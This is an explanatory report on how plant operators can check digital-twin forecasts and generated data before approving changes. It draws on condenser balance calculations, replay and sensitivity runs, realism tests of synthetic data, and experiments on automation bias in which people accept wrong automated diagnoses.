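At full feed, the vapour reaching the condenser must supply both the reflux and the distillate, so its flow is 80 + 73.2 = 153.2 kmol/h. Suppose that a clean condenser with its cooling-water valve fully open can condense 200 kmol/h, and that temperatures stay fixed. The model sets the condenser's capacity at 90 percent of that figure, but deposits have reduced its actual capacity to 70 percent.

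| | Model | Real plant |
|---|---|---|
| Condensing capacity | 180 kmol/h | 140 kmol/h |
| Vapour arriving at full feed | 153.2 kmol/h | 153.2 kmol/h |
| Vapour condensed | 153.2 kmol/h | 140 kmol/h |
| Vapour accumulating | 0 | 13.2 kmol/h |
| Column pressure | Steady | Rising |

Both columns of figures obey the balance. In the model, 153.2 kmol arrives each hour and 153.2 condenses. In the real plant, 140 condenses and 13.2 stays behind as vapour, which also adds up to 153.2. Vyas and Mercangöz's equation for the pressure is

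dP/dt = (V − F) / C

where V is the vapour arriving, F is the vapour condensed and C describes how much vapour the column can hold for each bar of pressure. The model's pressure stays flat because its F is too large. In a real column, rising pressure would also raise the condensing temperature and help the condenser catch up somewhat, which the assumption of fixed temperatures leaves out.

The liquid level in the drum would also show the problem, because it would fall if the pumps kept drawing off 153.2 kmol/h while only 140 arrived. Vyas and Mercangöz simulated a much worse condenser fault, in which effectiveness fell to 20 percent and nobody intervened. Low liquid in the drum shut the plant down about 13 minutes later, before high pressure could. An operator watching only the pressure would have missed the falling level that caused the shutdown.

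To find the error before approving the change, the operator needs to know how well the condenser is working now. The position of the cooling-water valve is a better indicator than the pressure, which stays steady because the controller opens the valve as far as necessary. At 80 percent feed, about 122.6 kmol/h of vapour reaches the condenser, assuming that the flows scale with the feed. If condensing capacity is proportional to valve opening, as in Vyas and Mercangöz's model, the valve should be about 68 percent open for a condenser with a capacity of 180 kmol/h and about 88 percent open for one with a capacity of 140 kmol/h.

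A controller can mask a problem of this kind. In one test, when the cooling water was made 3 degrees warmer, the controller moved the valve from about 60 to 69 percent open, and the column pressure strayed by at most 0.011 bar. The operator needs to check the water temperature as well as the valve position, because a valve that is unusually far open may mean warm water rather than a fouled condenser.

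### Limits, speed and order of events

A scenario can also fail by showing a machine doing something it couldn't do. In the acetone plant, an operator may set the column pressure anywhere between 0.90 and 1.12 bar, and the plant shuts down at 1.35 bar. These limits are easy to check, but Vyas and Mercangöz point out that a permitted setting does not guarantee a safe outcome. In one of their runs, an AI agent made a permitted cut to the liquid-level target for a leaking drum, and the plant shut down 23 minutes into the run instead of 46.

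An operator can often use a tank's size to work out how fast its level can change. The reactor's protective system acts when the reactor holds 72 kmol of liquid, and the operator may set its normal contents no higher than 60 kmol. With the outlet shut and 100 kmol/h coming in, adding the last 12 kmol would take about seven minutes. If a scenario starts within the permitted range and reaches the limit in two minutes, either the feed is much higher than normal or the simulation is wrong. The operator can also compare a scenario with past responses. In Vyas and Mercangöz's tests, the control loops took between 8 and 33 minutes to settle after a change of target. Reactor pressure was the slowest, so a scenario in which it recovers instantly would be suspicious.

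Worn equipment may perform below its rating. In one simulated fault, the hydrogen vent can open only a fifth of the way, so the control system and the protective system can both command it to open fully without producing any more flow. A scenario that assumes the vent opened as commanded will show the pressure falling. The operator should therefore look for a measured flow or valve position wherever the plant has one.

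Operators can also check the order of events, which they often know well. When the reflux pump stops, less liquid returns to the column, the top of the column gets hotter and the product becomes less pure. If nobody acts, low liquid in the column eventually shuts the plant down. If purity falls before the pump stops in a scenario, either the order is wrong or the fall has another cause, which the software's output should include.

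A scenario can have events in the correct order and still have the wrong cause. In the acetone plant, a restricted vent and a faulty pressure sensor can produce similar early symptoms, so an operator may read a well-ordered scenario about a restricted vent when the symptoms come from a faulty sensor. A simple diagnosis program ranked a true fault first in only 14 of 20 test cases.

### Running the model again

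Some errors show only when someone runs the model again. The operator may have to ask an engineer to do this, unless the software has a button for it.

In a replay, the twin receives the recorded inputs from a past event, and the operator compares its output with what happened. On the bottling line, the operator could enter the speed, cap batch and temperature from last month's jam and check whether the simulated machine jams at about the same time. Hua and colleagues contrast this with a looser method, which compares the plant's output with the model's without giving the model the plant's real inputs. The looser method needs less data, but it can hide errors that cancel out, such as too many jams and repairs that are too quick.

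The operator should ask for an event that engineers did not use to build the model and that involves the physics in question. For example, a jam on a cold day provides almost no evidence about caps that soften in the heat.

When no suitable past event exists, changing one input is a quicker check. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) describes a version of this check for sewage works. An engineer proposes a few control plans, and the simulator runs them all under the same forecast of outside conditions. The engineer compares the predicted levels of ammonium, nitrate, nitrous oxide and oxygen. Because the forecast is the same, any difference between the runs comes from the plans. The paper recommends the tool for screening plans before a shift or before deeper engineering review, not as a replacement for calibrated physical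 models.

This check would have helped with the fouled condenser. If the operator lowers the assumed effectiveness from 90 to 80 percent, capacity falls to 160 kmol/h, but the predicted pressure stays flat because only 153.2 kmol/h arrives. The predicted pressure starts to rise when effectiveness falls below about 77 percent (153.2 / 200), so a run at 70 percent shows an increase. These runs don't measure how fouled the real condenser is, but they show that the forecast depends on the assumed effectiveness, and the operator can then inspect the valve.

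### The limits of past validation

Operators can check the validated range with almost no work if it is shown on the screen. The model's purpose matters too, and Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, call for a new validation whenever that purpose changes. If engineers validated the bottling twin for forecasting daily output, they need to validate it again for predicting jams, even at a familiar speed. Sargent likewise recommends judging a model separately for each question it has to answer, and setting the required accuracy before or very early in development.

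A summary of the tested ranges can hide untested combinations. Suppose engineers tested the bottling line at full speed on hot days and at 90 percent speed on cool ones. If the screen lists the tested speeds and temperatures separately, running at 90 percent speed on a hot day would fall within both ranges, even though nobody had tested that combination.

The validated range of an operating plant grows slowly. Mertens and Denil assume that engineers can't experiment freely on a working system and must use data from its normal operation, perhaps with a few tests during scheduled downtime. Comparisons therefore accumulate for ordinary conditions, but the scenarios that most need careful review often involve unusual ones.

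### Comparing the first predictions with the plant

Once a change begins, the operator can compare the simulation with what actually happens. If the acetone plant moves towards full feed in small steps, the operator can soon distinguish between the two condensers by the pressure and valve position at each step. This is the only check in the table that uses evidence from the period the scenario describes, and it suits changes that the operator can reverse. It gives less protection when the trouble comes late, because a forecast of a jam in six hours may match the line perfectly for the first thirty minutes whether or not the jam happens.

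Engineers can also run such comparisons continuously, even when no one has proposed a change. Mertens and Denil demonstrate this on a laboratory crane of about 50 by 70 centimetres, a tenth-scale model of the cranes that unload container ships. For each move, software uses the twin's model to plan a path that leaves the container swinging as little as possible. The crane follows the path while sensors record its motion, and the simulator runs the same path. Other software then calculates the difference between the recorded and simulated motion.

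One of their measures is the root mean square error,

RMSE = √[ (1/N) Σ (Pᵢ − Dᵢ)² ]

where Pᵢ is a prediction, Dᵢ is the matching measurement and N is the number of pairs. Suppose the acetone twin predicts a column pressure of 1.00 bar for six readings in a row, and the plant gives 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03, 1.04 and 1.05. The RMSE is 0.03 bar and the largest error is 5 percent, neither of which sounds alarming when the plant shuts down at 1.35. But the errors grow with every reading. Both measures would come out the same if the six readings arrived in a random order, so an operator who looks at the two lines on a graph may notice a trend that the summary numbers miss. Lucio and colleagues make a related criticism of validation methods that treat each check as an isolated event, because they can overlook gradual drift.

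The right measure depends on the process. Some methods stretch or compress time to line up two records before comparing them. Mertens and Denil consider this useful for a production line, where the number of products matters more than exactly when each one appears. They avoid it for the crane because they also want to check the timing of the swing.

When the twin doesn't match the machine, engineers have to find the cause. Mertens and Denil first re-estimate the model's parameters from recorded data. If that doesn't restore the match, the machine has changed in a way that the equations don't describe, and engineers need a different model. Re-estimation can also restore the match without identifying the right cause. In the acetone plant, either a fouled condenser or warmer cooling water could explain the same loss of condensing capacity, so software without a water temperature reading could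 correct for the wrong one. The twin would then match today's pressure but predict it incorrectly when the weather changed.

Most of the methods Lucio and colleagues reviewed detect a deviation without identifying its source. None of the studies reported a false-alarm rate or tested sensitivity to noise, and most used simulated cases or laboratories. Lucio and colleagues add that people tend to ignore alerts that give no guidance about what to do. Comparing only the plant's total output can make diagnosis even harder. Hua and colleagues warn that it may miss one component drifting away from its model.

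*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) notes that these methods generally need real observations made under the same inputs as the predictions, and that validation may have to wait until operation pauses. The review recommends methods that monitor incoming data for drift and signal when a full validation is due.

### Reality anchors

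All these checks depend on the operator having the right information. *Reality anchor methodology* (Camara Dit Pinto, Villeneuve and colleagues, 2024) examines what information lets operators relate a digital twin to the real plant, and calls each item of it a reality anchor. An anchor should help the operator perceive what is happening, understand it and predict what will happen next. Psychologists call the combination of these three situation awareness.

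The researchers developed a three-step method and tried it on a methane leak aboard a fictional offshore oil and gas vessel, modelled on one of TotalEnergies' own. In the first step, they read three company documents on safety and gas detection, interviewed operators, and listed the mental and physical resources needed for each task. The interviews mattered because the control room's real procedure was shorter than the official one and used different sources of information. The paper gives the number of anchors as 29 but lists 31, including alarm sounds, the position and flow rate of the leak, wind direction, camera images, equipment pressure, and permits showing who is working nearby.

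Second, the researchers built a prototype with one screen for the process and another for the surroundings. It was not connected to a real vessel. A researcher secretly controlled the simulated plant, changing values and starting leaks as needed. The team left out infrared images and performance trends, and used still pictures instead of live video.

In the third step, five operators with more than 15 years' experience each worked through five leak scenarios. One scenario had an alarm that no second sensor confirmed, and another had an intermittent alarm that could have come from a failing sensor or a very small leak. The operators rated their own awareness, wrote reports on what had happened, and thought aloud while a camera recorded the screens.

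The operators' reports relied mostly on alarms and detectors, followed by the affected equipment and people in the area. Every element they used to describe a situation was already on the researchers' list. The location of the leak was on screen during at least half of the operators' actions. Most operators opened the work permits at least once, even when no work was under way. Few opened the detailed weather readings, and operators rarely looked up a sensor's name. The scenarios came from real events, but operators rated them as less familiar than the researchers expected. Camara Dit Pinto and colleagues suggest that this was because the site was unfamiliar and the sensors were new, and conclude that operators need to know the site as well as the type of event.

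The results are most useful for designing a review screen. They suggest that operators look first for where something is happening, which instruments agree and who is nearby. This information would help them check a starting state or spot a missing event. But the written reports did not mention the pressure sensors, and a balance or condenser check depends on that kind of reading. A screen built only around what operators ask for in a gas leak could therefore leave out the data needed to detect a bad model.

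The evidence for this is thin. The researchers had no eye tracker, so they know what information was on screen but not what the operators looked at. The awareness ratings were self-reported. All five scenarios concerned an emergency in progress. None contained a deliberate error in the twin, so the study doesn't measure how often operators catch wrong scenarios.

### Completeness and probability

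A scenario could pass every check in the table and still be a poor basis for a decision, because it is only one of the things that might happen. Vyas and Mercangöz built their test cases from ten faults. Taking those faults one, two or three at a time gives 175 combinations, ignoring when each fault begins, and the benchmark contains 20. That is a reasonable size for a benchmark, but an operator who reviews one of the 20 learns nothing about the 155 combinations left out.

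The ten faults are also only the ones somebody chose to include. The simulator has no equations for flooding, in which liquid backs up inside the column, so no combination of its faults will produce it. To find such gaps, someone has to compare the list of scenarios with accident records, maintenance logs and the memories of people who have worked on the plant.

The operator also needs information from outside the scenario to judge how probable it is. A condenser could be at 90 percent effectiveness or at 70 percent, and checking the arithmetic of each case won't show which is more likely. Maintenance records might help. If the condenser had fallen to 70 percent by this point in three of its last ten cleaning cycles, the operator would have good reason to inspect it before returning to full feed, even if the steady pressure looked believable.

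## Why a realistic scenario can still be wrong

A reviewer who has no plant readings and no second simulation run must judge a scenario largely by how real it looks. Researchers measure how well people can tell real examples from generated ones with a visual Turing test, in which participants see a shuffled mix and label each example as real or generated. When half the examples are real, someone who guesses will be right about 50 percent of the time.

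### Circuit boards that specialists could not tell apart

An early industrial example comes from a manufacturer of circuit boards for automatic car gearboxes. In *Composite Score for Anomaly Detection in Imbalanced Real-World Industrial Dataset*, Bougaham, El Adoui and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network only on photographs of defect-free boards. The network redraws a photograph of any board as it would look without defects, and software then compares the two pictures. A large difference suggests a defect. The redrawn pictures have to be realistic, because otherwise defect-free boards would also differ from their copies and set off false alarms.

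To test this realism, the researchers showed five specialists 50 original photographs and 50 redrawn ones, all of boards without defects. The specialists had 16 seconds for each picture and could not confer. On average they told original from redrawn correctly 59.8 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 13.9 percentage points. One of them scored 87 percent, so the other four averaged 53 percent, barely better than guessing.

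The top scorer, who designed defect-detection software for another production line, had noticed that the network blurred the dots of the serial-number barcode. The blur was a good way to spot a redrawn picture but little help in judging a board, because defects are very unlikely in the barcode area.

Bougaham and colleagues call the low average "a key argument for the users to adopt the algorithm". That is reasonable from a developer's point of view, because developers often train an image generator against a second network built to detect its fakes, and here the specialists took that network's role. If they can't do better than chance, the generator is working as intended.

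The same score means that a reviewer cannot filter out the generated items by looking at them. Those items can still be accurate, but if the network did make mistakes on these boards, most of the specialists could not see them in 16 seconds.

The test also left out defective boards, which matter most. When a component is missing, the network is supposed to draw it back in. The redrawn picture can convincingly show a board that could exist and still be wrong about the one on the conveyor. The software relies on that error to find the defect, but a reviewer who saw only the redrawn picture would pass the board.

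### Signals are harder to judge than pictures

Much industrial data consists of time series of sensor readings. *A Survey of Transformer Enabled Time Series Synthesis* (2024) points out that people can judge pictures of familiar things by eye, but time series are foreign to everyday experience. No published study appears to have asked plant operators to tell real sensor recordings from generated ones. The closest tests come from medicine, where some specialists listen to signals as part of their job.

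Surgeons who treat Parkinson's disease with an implanted electrode position it in the brain partly by listening to the electrical activity around its tip. In *MerGen*, Martin, Sauleau and colleagues (2025) generated such recordings for training clinicians. Each participant judged which of 131 recordings were real (about half were), and could both hear the signals and see them on a screen. Eleven novices were right 49.5 percent of the time, and four experts 51.9 percent.

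The experts recognised 37.5 percent of the synthetic recordings but mistook 34.3 percent of the real ones for synthetic. If a plant's reviewers performed like these experts on 800 real recordings and 200 synthetic ones, they would discard 75 synthetic recordings and 274 real ones. The synthetic share of the remaining recordings would fall only from 20 to 19 percent.

Martin and colleagues plotted 28 real recordings beside their generated counterparts and saw that real nerve cells tend to fire in rhythmic bursts, while the generated ones fired more often and with less structure. The experts still did little better than chance, even though they had seen one full real set and one simulated set before they began.

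### Three different questions

A reviewer who approves a scenario as "realistic" may mean that it looks real, that it could happen, or that its label or predicted consequence is correct.

A simulated recording can be realistic and still have the wrong label. Suppose a generator produces a ten-second vibration recording for the capping machine on the bottling line and labels it "worn bearing". A technician finds that it looks just like the recordings on file, and the machine could vibrate that way. But a healthy machine makes this vibration when it handles heavier caps. A predictor trained on many such recordings will then report worn bearings whenever the machine handles heavier caps.

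| Scenario | Looks real? | Could happen? | Label or outcome correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration of a healthy machine, labelled "worn bearing" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Last month's jam, typed in as one rounded reading a minute | No | Yes, it did | Yes |
| Smooth animation of a tank that fills faster than its pump can deliver | Yes | No | No |
| Acetone column with steady pressure at full feed, although its condenser is fouled | Yes | Only with a cleaner condenser | No |

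The first two questions can have different answers when chemists plan how to make a new molecule. *SureRoute* (2026) describes software that proposes a route, which is the set of starting materials and reactions that lead to the molecule. Standard tests score whether the proposed starting materials match a known reaction. A route can look reasonable by that measure and still be unsuitable to carry out, so the developers built a test from 350 industrial molecules with expert-validated routes.

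The third question is the hardest to answer by looking or listening, as a small study of heart sounds illustrates. In *Diffusion-Based Heart Sound Generation*, Bao, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to produce four-second clips of normal or abnormal hearts. Two cardiologists listened to 40 real clips and 20 generated ones, and judged 17 and 16 of the generated clips plausible. Ten of the 20 were meant to be abnormal, but one cardiologist called only two of those abnormal and the other only one.

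The cardiologists also recognised only five and three of the 20 real abnormal clips, so their answers don't show that the generator mislabelled its clips. Four-second clips may be too short, and a clip can miss the murmur that made doctors label the whole recording abnormal. So knowing that the cardiologists accepted a clip as a heart sound gave almost no information about whether its label was right.

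A software classifier recognised 87.4 percent of real abnormal clips but only 70.4 percent of 500 generated ones, which suggests that some generated clips had lost the abnormality. This result is clearer than that of the listening test, which was only a pilot with two listeners and 20 generated clips.

The best recent industrial evidence on this point comes from *FactoryNet* (2026) and involves no human reviewers. The dataset covers 57,000 runs of industrial machines, 42,000 of them synthetic, with 27 kinds of labelled anomaly. *FactoryNet* reports that an uncalibrated simulator gave no detectable fault signal on either of two robots. The signal was still missing after the simulated data was adjusted so that its statistical features had the same distribution as the real data.

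Motor current distinguished faulty runs from healthy ones in cases where the measured motion of the robot's tool was nearly useless. When the developers calibrated the simulator to reproduce motor current, it recovered one fault on the real robot, a problem with the payload. A reviewer of these simulations would naturally watch the arm move, but that motion carried the least information about the fault.

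Synthetic data can be useful without being right in every respect. In *SynSur*, Kühn (2026) generated pictures of pitted ball screws (a machine part) and scratched phone screens to train defect detectors. Synthetic pictures alone did not replace real ones, but adding them to real ones improved detection in some set-ups, especially where real pictures were scarce. This comparison tests whether the pictures help a detector learn, which a visual Turing test does not.

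### Triage cases that doctors could not tell apart

One test from emergency medicine uses written scenarios, which are closer to what an operator might read on a screen. After a disaster, medical teams sort casualties into four groups by urgency. START, a widely used set of rules for this, is based only on whether a person can walk, how they are breathing, their circulation and whether they can follow simple commands. Real records of such events are scarce, so *Syn-STARTS* (Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 2,000 cases for testing other AI models.

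Three doctors each saw 20 pairs of cases from the same urgency group and had to pick the synthetic case in each pair. The other case came from a collection that researchers had compiled by hand from training materials, so neither was a record of a real patient. The doctors could not tell which case was synthetic.

Software, not the doctors, checked whether the urgency labels were correct. It applied the START rules to each case's vital signs and checked that the description matched them. This division of work is sensible, because rules are enough to determine the label, while a person can judge whether the story makes sense. But it means the doctors' result is evidence only about how realistic the cases seemed.

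The cases differed in a way that the doctors' test could not show. Six AI models sorted both the hand-compiled cases and sets of synthetic cases with the same mix of labels, and four of the six did much better on the synthetic ones:

| AI model | Correct on hand-compiled cases | Correct on synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 66% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 85% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64% | 86% |
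| GPT-4 | 72% | 85% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 21% |

Hagiwara and colleagues emphasise that the two sets of scores are strongly correlated (r = 0.92). The synthetic cases are therefore a fair guide to which models are better, but a much worse guide to how good each model is. One likely reason is that the automatic checks favour descriptions that state the deciding vital signs plainly. The synthetic sets also used fewer different words, about 187 on average against 310 in a hand-compiled set of the same size. The hand-compiled cases may also have faults, so the lower scores on them are not necessarily the true ones.

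A plant's test library could have the same problem. The engineers might find every synthetic fault as convincing as the ones their colleagues wrote, and the software might pass 92 percent of the synthetic faults but would have passed 66 percent of the colleagues' faults.

### Ratings of generated driving scenes

The self-driving car industry has gone further than most in generating scenarios. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) covers 91 studies, most of them about creating or adapting test scenarios. In several studies, researchers asked people to rate the generated scenes rather than to tell them apart from real ones.

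In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024), Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues compared people's judgements with a common automatic measure, under which a car passes a test if it stays in its lane. Fifty participants watched simulated drives on a screen and through a virtual-reality headset, with and without obstacles on the road. They rated the safety of the drives from 1 to 5, and later rated the realism of the two simulators.

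Participants broadly agreed with the automatic measure, rating the drives that passed as safer than those that failed. Obstacles made failed drives seem much less safe but did not significantly change how safe passed drives seemed. Participants also felt safer when they could control the car's speed from a keyboard. This feeling was probably partly justified, because they could slow down, but the car still steered itself and sometimes left the road.

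The participants' comments show what people mean by "realistic". Birchler and colleagues sorted 100 comments into categories, placing some in more than one, which gave 141 entries. Forty-six entries were about how objects and scenery looked, and 18 were about the feeling of being in the car. Only 27 were about physical behaviour, such as how cars move and crash, and ten were about traffic rules and sensible driving. A realism score from these participants would reflect the graphics at least as much as the physics.

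Participants judged content more directly in a later study, *Text2Scenario* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2025), which used language models to turn written descriptions into simulated traffic scenarios. Fifteen automotive and transport students watched 23 scenarios, chosen at random from 368. They scored each from 0 to 1 on how well the video matched its description (average 0.97) and whether the traffic behaved normally (average 0.95).

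Another measurement in the same study makes these scores less reassuring. The researchers compared the language model's reading of each description, item by item, with labels from human experts. The best model matched the experts' labels 92 percent of the time overall, but only 74 percent of the time on whether another road user should yield, speed up or slow down, and 77 percent on whether it should change lanes. The students rated only a small sample, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Still, a viewer can easily think a video matches its description even though one car brakes when it should have accelerated.

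In *From Particles to Perils*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used their software to search for starting positions of cars, cyclists and pedestrians that are likely to make a self-driving system fail. Thirty licensed drivers watched 12 randomly selected videos and rated how realistic the surrounding vehicles' paths were. Every video had a median rating above neutral, though one had a mean below it. The raters agreed well, with a weighted kappa of 0.714 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

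High ratings like these show that people who know traffic noticed little wrong in the videos, but not that the tyres had the right grip or that the same crash would happen on a real road. Liang and colleagues asked only about the surrounding vehicles, not about the self-driving car's response. Agreement between raters doesn't settle these questions either, because 30 people watching the same video all lack the same information.

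People are also better placed to judge simulated driving than simulated industrial faults. Most adults have watched thousands of hours of traffic, but an operator may have seen a particular fault once or never.

### What people do notice

Supporters of expert review can fairly say that people catch errors that the automatic measures miss. Birchler and colleagues describe one simulated car that drives over a speed bump at 50 kilometres an hour and heads for solid roadside posts, and another that goes through a red light. Both tests passed because the cars stayed in their lanes, although anyone watching would object to the driving.

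The students who rated Text2Scenario found real faults too. They gave a low score to a scenario in which a car was supposed to lose control on a wet road. The simulation hardly showed the water and had no value for the road's reduced friction, so the skid was unconvincing. They also marked down one in which the traffic did not behave normally. Cai and colleagues suggest that experienced drivers expect road users to react to one another, which the scenario files did not provide for.

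*Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection* (2026) describes a screening step in which a person familiar with the defects compares each generated picture with real reference pictures and accepts or rejects it. The stated goal is to catch obvious failures, not to find the best images. The reviewer rejected few pictures, but the rejection rate alone doesn't show whether the generator was good or the reviewer was lenient.

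These examples are good reasons to have a person review scenarios, but they all involve visible errors, such as a missed red light or a skid without water. Errors involving the fouled condenser or the robot's motor current aren't visible, so a reviewer needs measurements or a physical check.

### Rare events that look wrong

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a scenario because it is unfamiliar. Engineers want synthetic data mainly for rare faults, so the most valuable scenarios may look the least plausible.

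A driver in Liang and colleagues' study gave a low rating to a video in which two cars changed lanes at the same moment and collided, writing, "I don't think this would happen in the real world." Such crashes do happen, though the movements in the video may have been unrealistic. Most of the other raters did not share the objection, and a team that removed every scene someone objected to would lose some of the crashes it had set out to find. Liang and colleagues plan to add traffic rules to make their scenarios more realistic. That could reduce constant lane changing, which raters also complained about, but strict rules would leave out the real drivers who break them.

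Experience is a limited guide to whether a scenario is plausible. Suppose a fault occurs at random times on a line, on average once in 20 years. An operator who has worked there for ten years has about a 61 percent chance of never having seen it (e<sup>−0.5</sup>). If this operator rejects unfamiliar scenarios, the fault will probably disappear from the training data, and the predictor will not learn to recognise it.

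Automatic plausibility filters can also remove valid examples. Bao and colleagues measured whether each generated heart sound had a steady rhythm and no sudden spikes, and considered using these measurements to select the most plausible clips. They warn that strict selection could remove faint or irregular murmurs and push the "abnormal" clips towards normal. The remaining clips would represent disease less accurately, even though they sounded better.

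None of these studies counted how many valid rare events reviewers rejected, so the size of the problem is unknown. A plant could reduce the problem by asking reviewers for a reason with each rejection, as Liang and colleagues did for ratings below neutral. An engineer can check a reason like "The tank cannot fill that fast" against the pump's rating. If the reviewer writes "I have never seen that happen," that is a reason to search the maintenance records before deleting the scenario.

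## Why people accept wrong advice they could have checked

The specialists who struggled to tell redrawn circuit boards from originals had only the pictures to judge by. Operators can often check at least some of the plant's readings. But experiments on automated fault diagnosis show that people accept wrong advice even when they could see the readings that refute it with one mouse click.

### A life-support plant with hidden readings

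The most detailed evidence comes from psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology, who used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits, and runs itself until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. A red light then comes on, and the participant has to find the cause and order the right repair. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the participant orders the wrong repair, the light stays red.

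An automated aid displays a diagnosis for each fault. Its most automated version also carries out the whole repair once the participant confirms the diagnosis, so confirming is much like pressing the approve button on the bottling line.

The readings needed to check a diagnosis are hidden until participants click on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph. The values disappear after 10 seconds, and the software logs every click. The researchers listed in advance the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, usually two to four. They compared the log with this list to see which of those readings each person had opened before deciding.

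Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 engineering students. The students first spent about four hours learning to run the system and diagnose seven faults without help, and only those who passed a 45-minute test on another day could take part. The researchers then introduced the aid, said it was reliable but not perfect, and told the students to always cross-check it. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared about twice a minute, so they had to divide their attention between checking the aid and other work.

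The aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. For half of the students, it was also wrong once at the start. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. The researchers then asked the student what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to each other.

### How many followed the wrong diagnosis

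| Earlier experience of the aid | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had never seen it fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| Had seen it fail once | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Seeing the aid fail once early on made students much less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis and led them to check a little more. In the longer sessions, students who had seen it fail opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings before responding to correct diagnoses, against 92.0 percent for the others. Each student was scored on only one wrong diagnosis, so the 20.4 percent is the share of people who missed one particular error. It can't be used to estimate how often one person would miss errors over a year.

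Other experiments with the same simulation gave very different rates. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) puts the range in earlier studies at 21 to 75 percent. The top of that range comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), in which 74 percent of the 23 students accepted a wrong diagnosis. The spread is too wide for any of these rates to be a good estimate for a real plant.

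Bahner and colleagues tested whether experience of one kind of failure protects people against another. During training, half of their students saw the aid fail to raise an alarm for two of ten faults. The other half were only told that failures could happen. When the aid missed another fault in the test, 80 percent of the students who had only been told about failures overlooked it, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen them. After one such miss, the students who had only been told made this omission error much less often, and by the second miss the two groups were about equal.

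The experience made no difference to commission errors. Students in both groups were about equally likely to accept the wrong diagnosis at the end. If operators respond the same way, someone who has seen the software fail to predict a jam may watch the capping machine more closely but be no more sceptical of the next simulated shift.

Manzey and colleagues also tested whether it matters how much the aid does. They divided 56 students into four groups of 14, one of which worked without an aid. For the other three, the aid gave only a diagnosis, gave a diagnosis and a list of actions, or carried out the actions itself. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 6, 7 and 5 students in these three groups followed, respectively. The differences were not statistically significant, but groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

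In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. The fault was therefore not too hard for students with this training, which is good evidence that the advice caused most of the errors.

Taking the aid away would still have made the students less accurate overall. When its advice was right, they diagnosed almost every fault correctly, while the unaided group got about 91 percent right. Over all 19 faults in this part of the experiment, the aided students were right about 98 percent of the time, but they caught the one wrong diagnosis only 57 percent of the time (24 of 42).

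Students also checked less when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6 percent of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, but 91.1 percent for the most complex faults, which also required them to change a setting and watch the response. Those with the most automated aid tended to open the readings but skip the extra step. The closest equivalent in scenario review is rerunning the simulation with one input changed, which may be among the first checks that busy operators drop.

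### Three routes to a commission error

Reichenbach and colleagues used the click logs and questions asked afterwards to work out how each of the 11 students in the 2010 study had gone wrong. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen.

Three of the four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, which would have fit the aid's wrong diagnosis, but it was actually much lower. The fourth could not recall how two of the readings related. Only one of the 11 followed the aid despite knowing that the readings contradicted it, and that person could not give a clear reason.

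The researchers describe the four as "looking but not seeing". Four people is a small sample, and questions asked afterwards partly test memory. However, only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked.

Timing data from the 56-student experiment support the same conclusion. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading when the readings conflicted with the diagnosis. Those who missed it moved on at their normal pace, although 11 of the 18 had opened everything they needed to catch it. Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who erred had all the evidence on screen at some point.

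On the bottling line, the three routes might look like this:

| Route | What a click log would show | Bottling-line example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete check | Some necessary readings never opened | The operator approves the slower shift without opening the starting values |
| Looking but not seeing | Everything opened, at the usual pace | The operator opens the starting values but does not register that they still list last week's caps |
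| Discounting the evidence | Everything opened, and more time on the conflict, if any | The operator notices the old caps but assumes the software has allowed for the change |

A log of opened pages would identify operators who never opened the relevant page, but not those who opened it without taking in the reading. Making operators open every page before the approve button works would have the same limitation. The software could check whether a reading has registered by asking the operator to enter it, such as the current cap batch. The AutoCAMS researchers used questions in a similar way, but only after the decision, so their results don't show whether asking beforehand would prevent errors.

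### How repeated success could reduce checking

Reichenbach and colleagues propose a feedback loop to explain why people check less. Each time the aid is right, the person trusts it a little more and puts less effort into checking. Because the aid is nearly always right, checking less saves time and has no bad consequences, which encourages the person to check even less next time. When the aid fails and the person notices, a second loop lowers trust and increases checking.

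Trust ratings in the experiment rose while the aid was right and dropped sharply after a failure. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early mistake. The students who had seen that mistake kept checking almost everything even after their trust had recovered.

The evidence that success reduces checking is weaker. Students did not open significantly fewer necessary readings as the two-hour session went on, and no more of them accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. In the 56-student experiment, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which was arguably sensible. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months or years, while laboratory experiments last only hours. The loop is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about a plant, but these experiments don't establish it.

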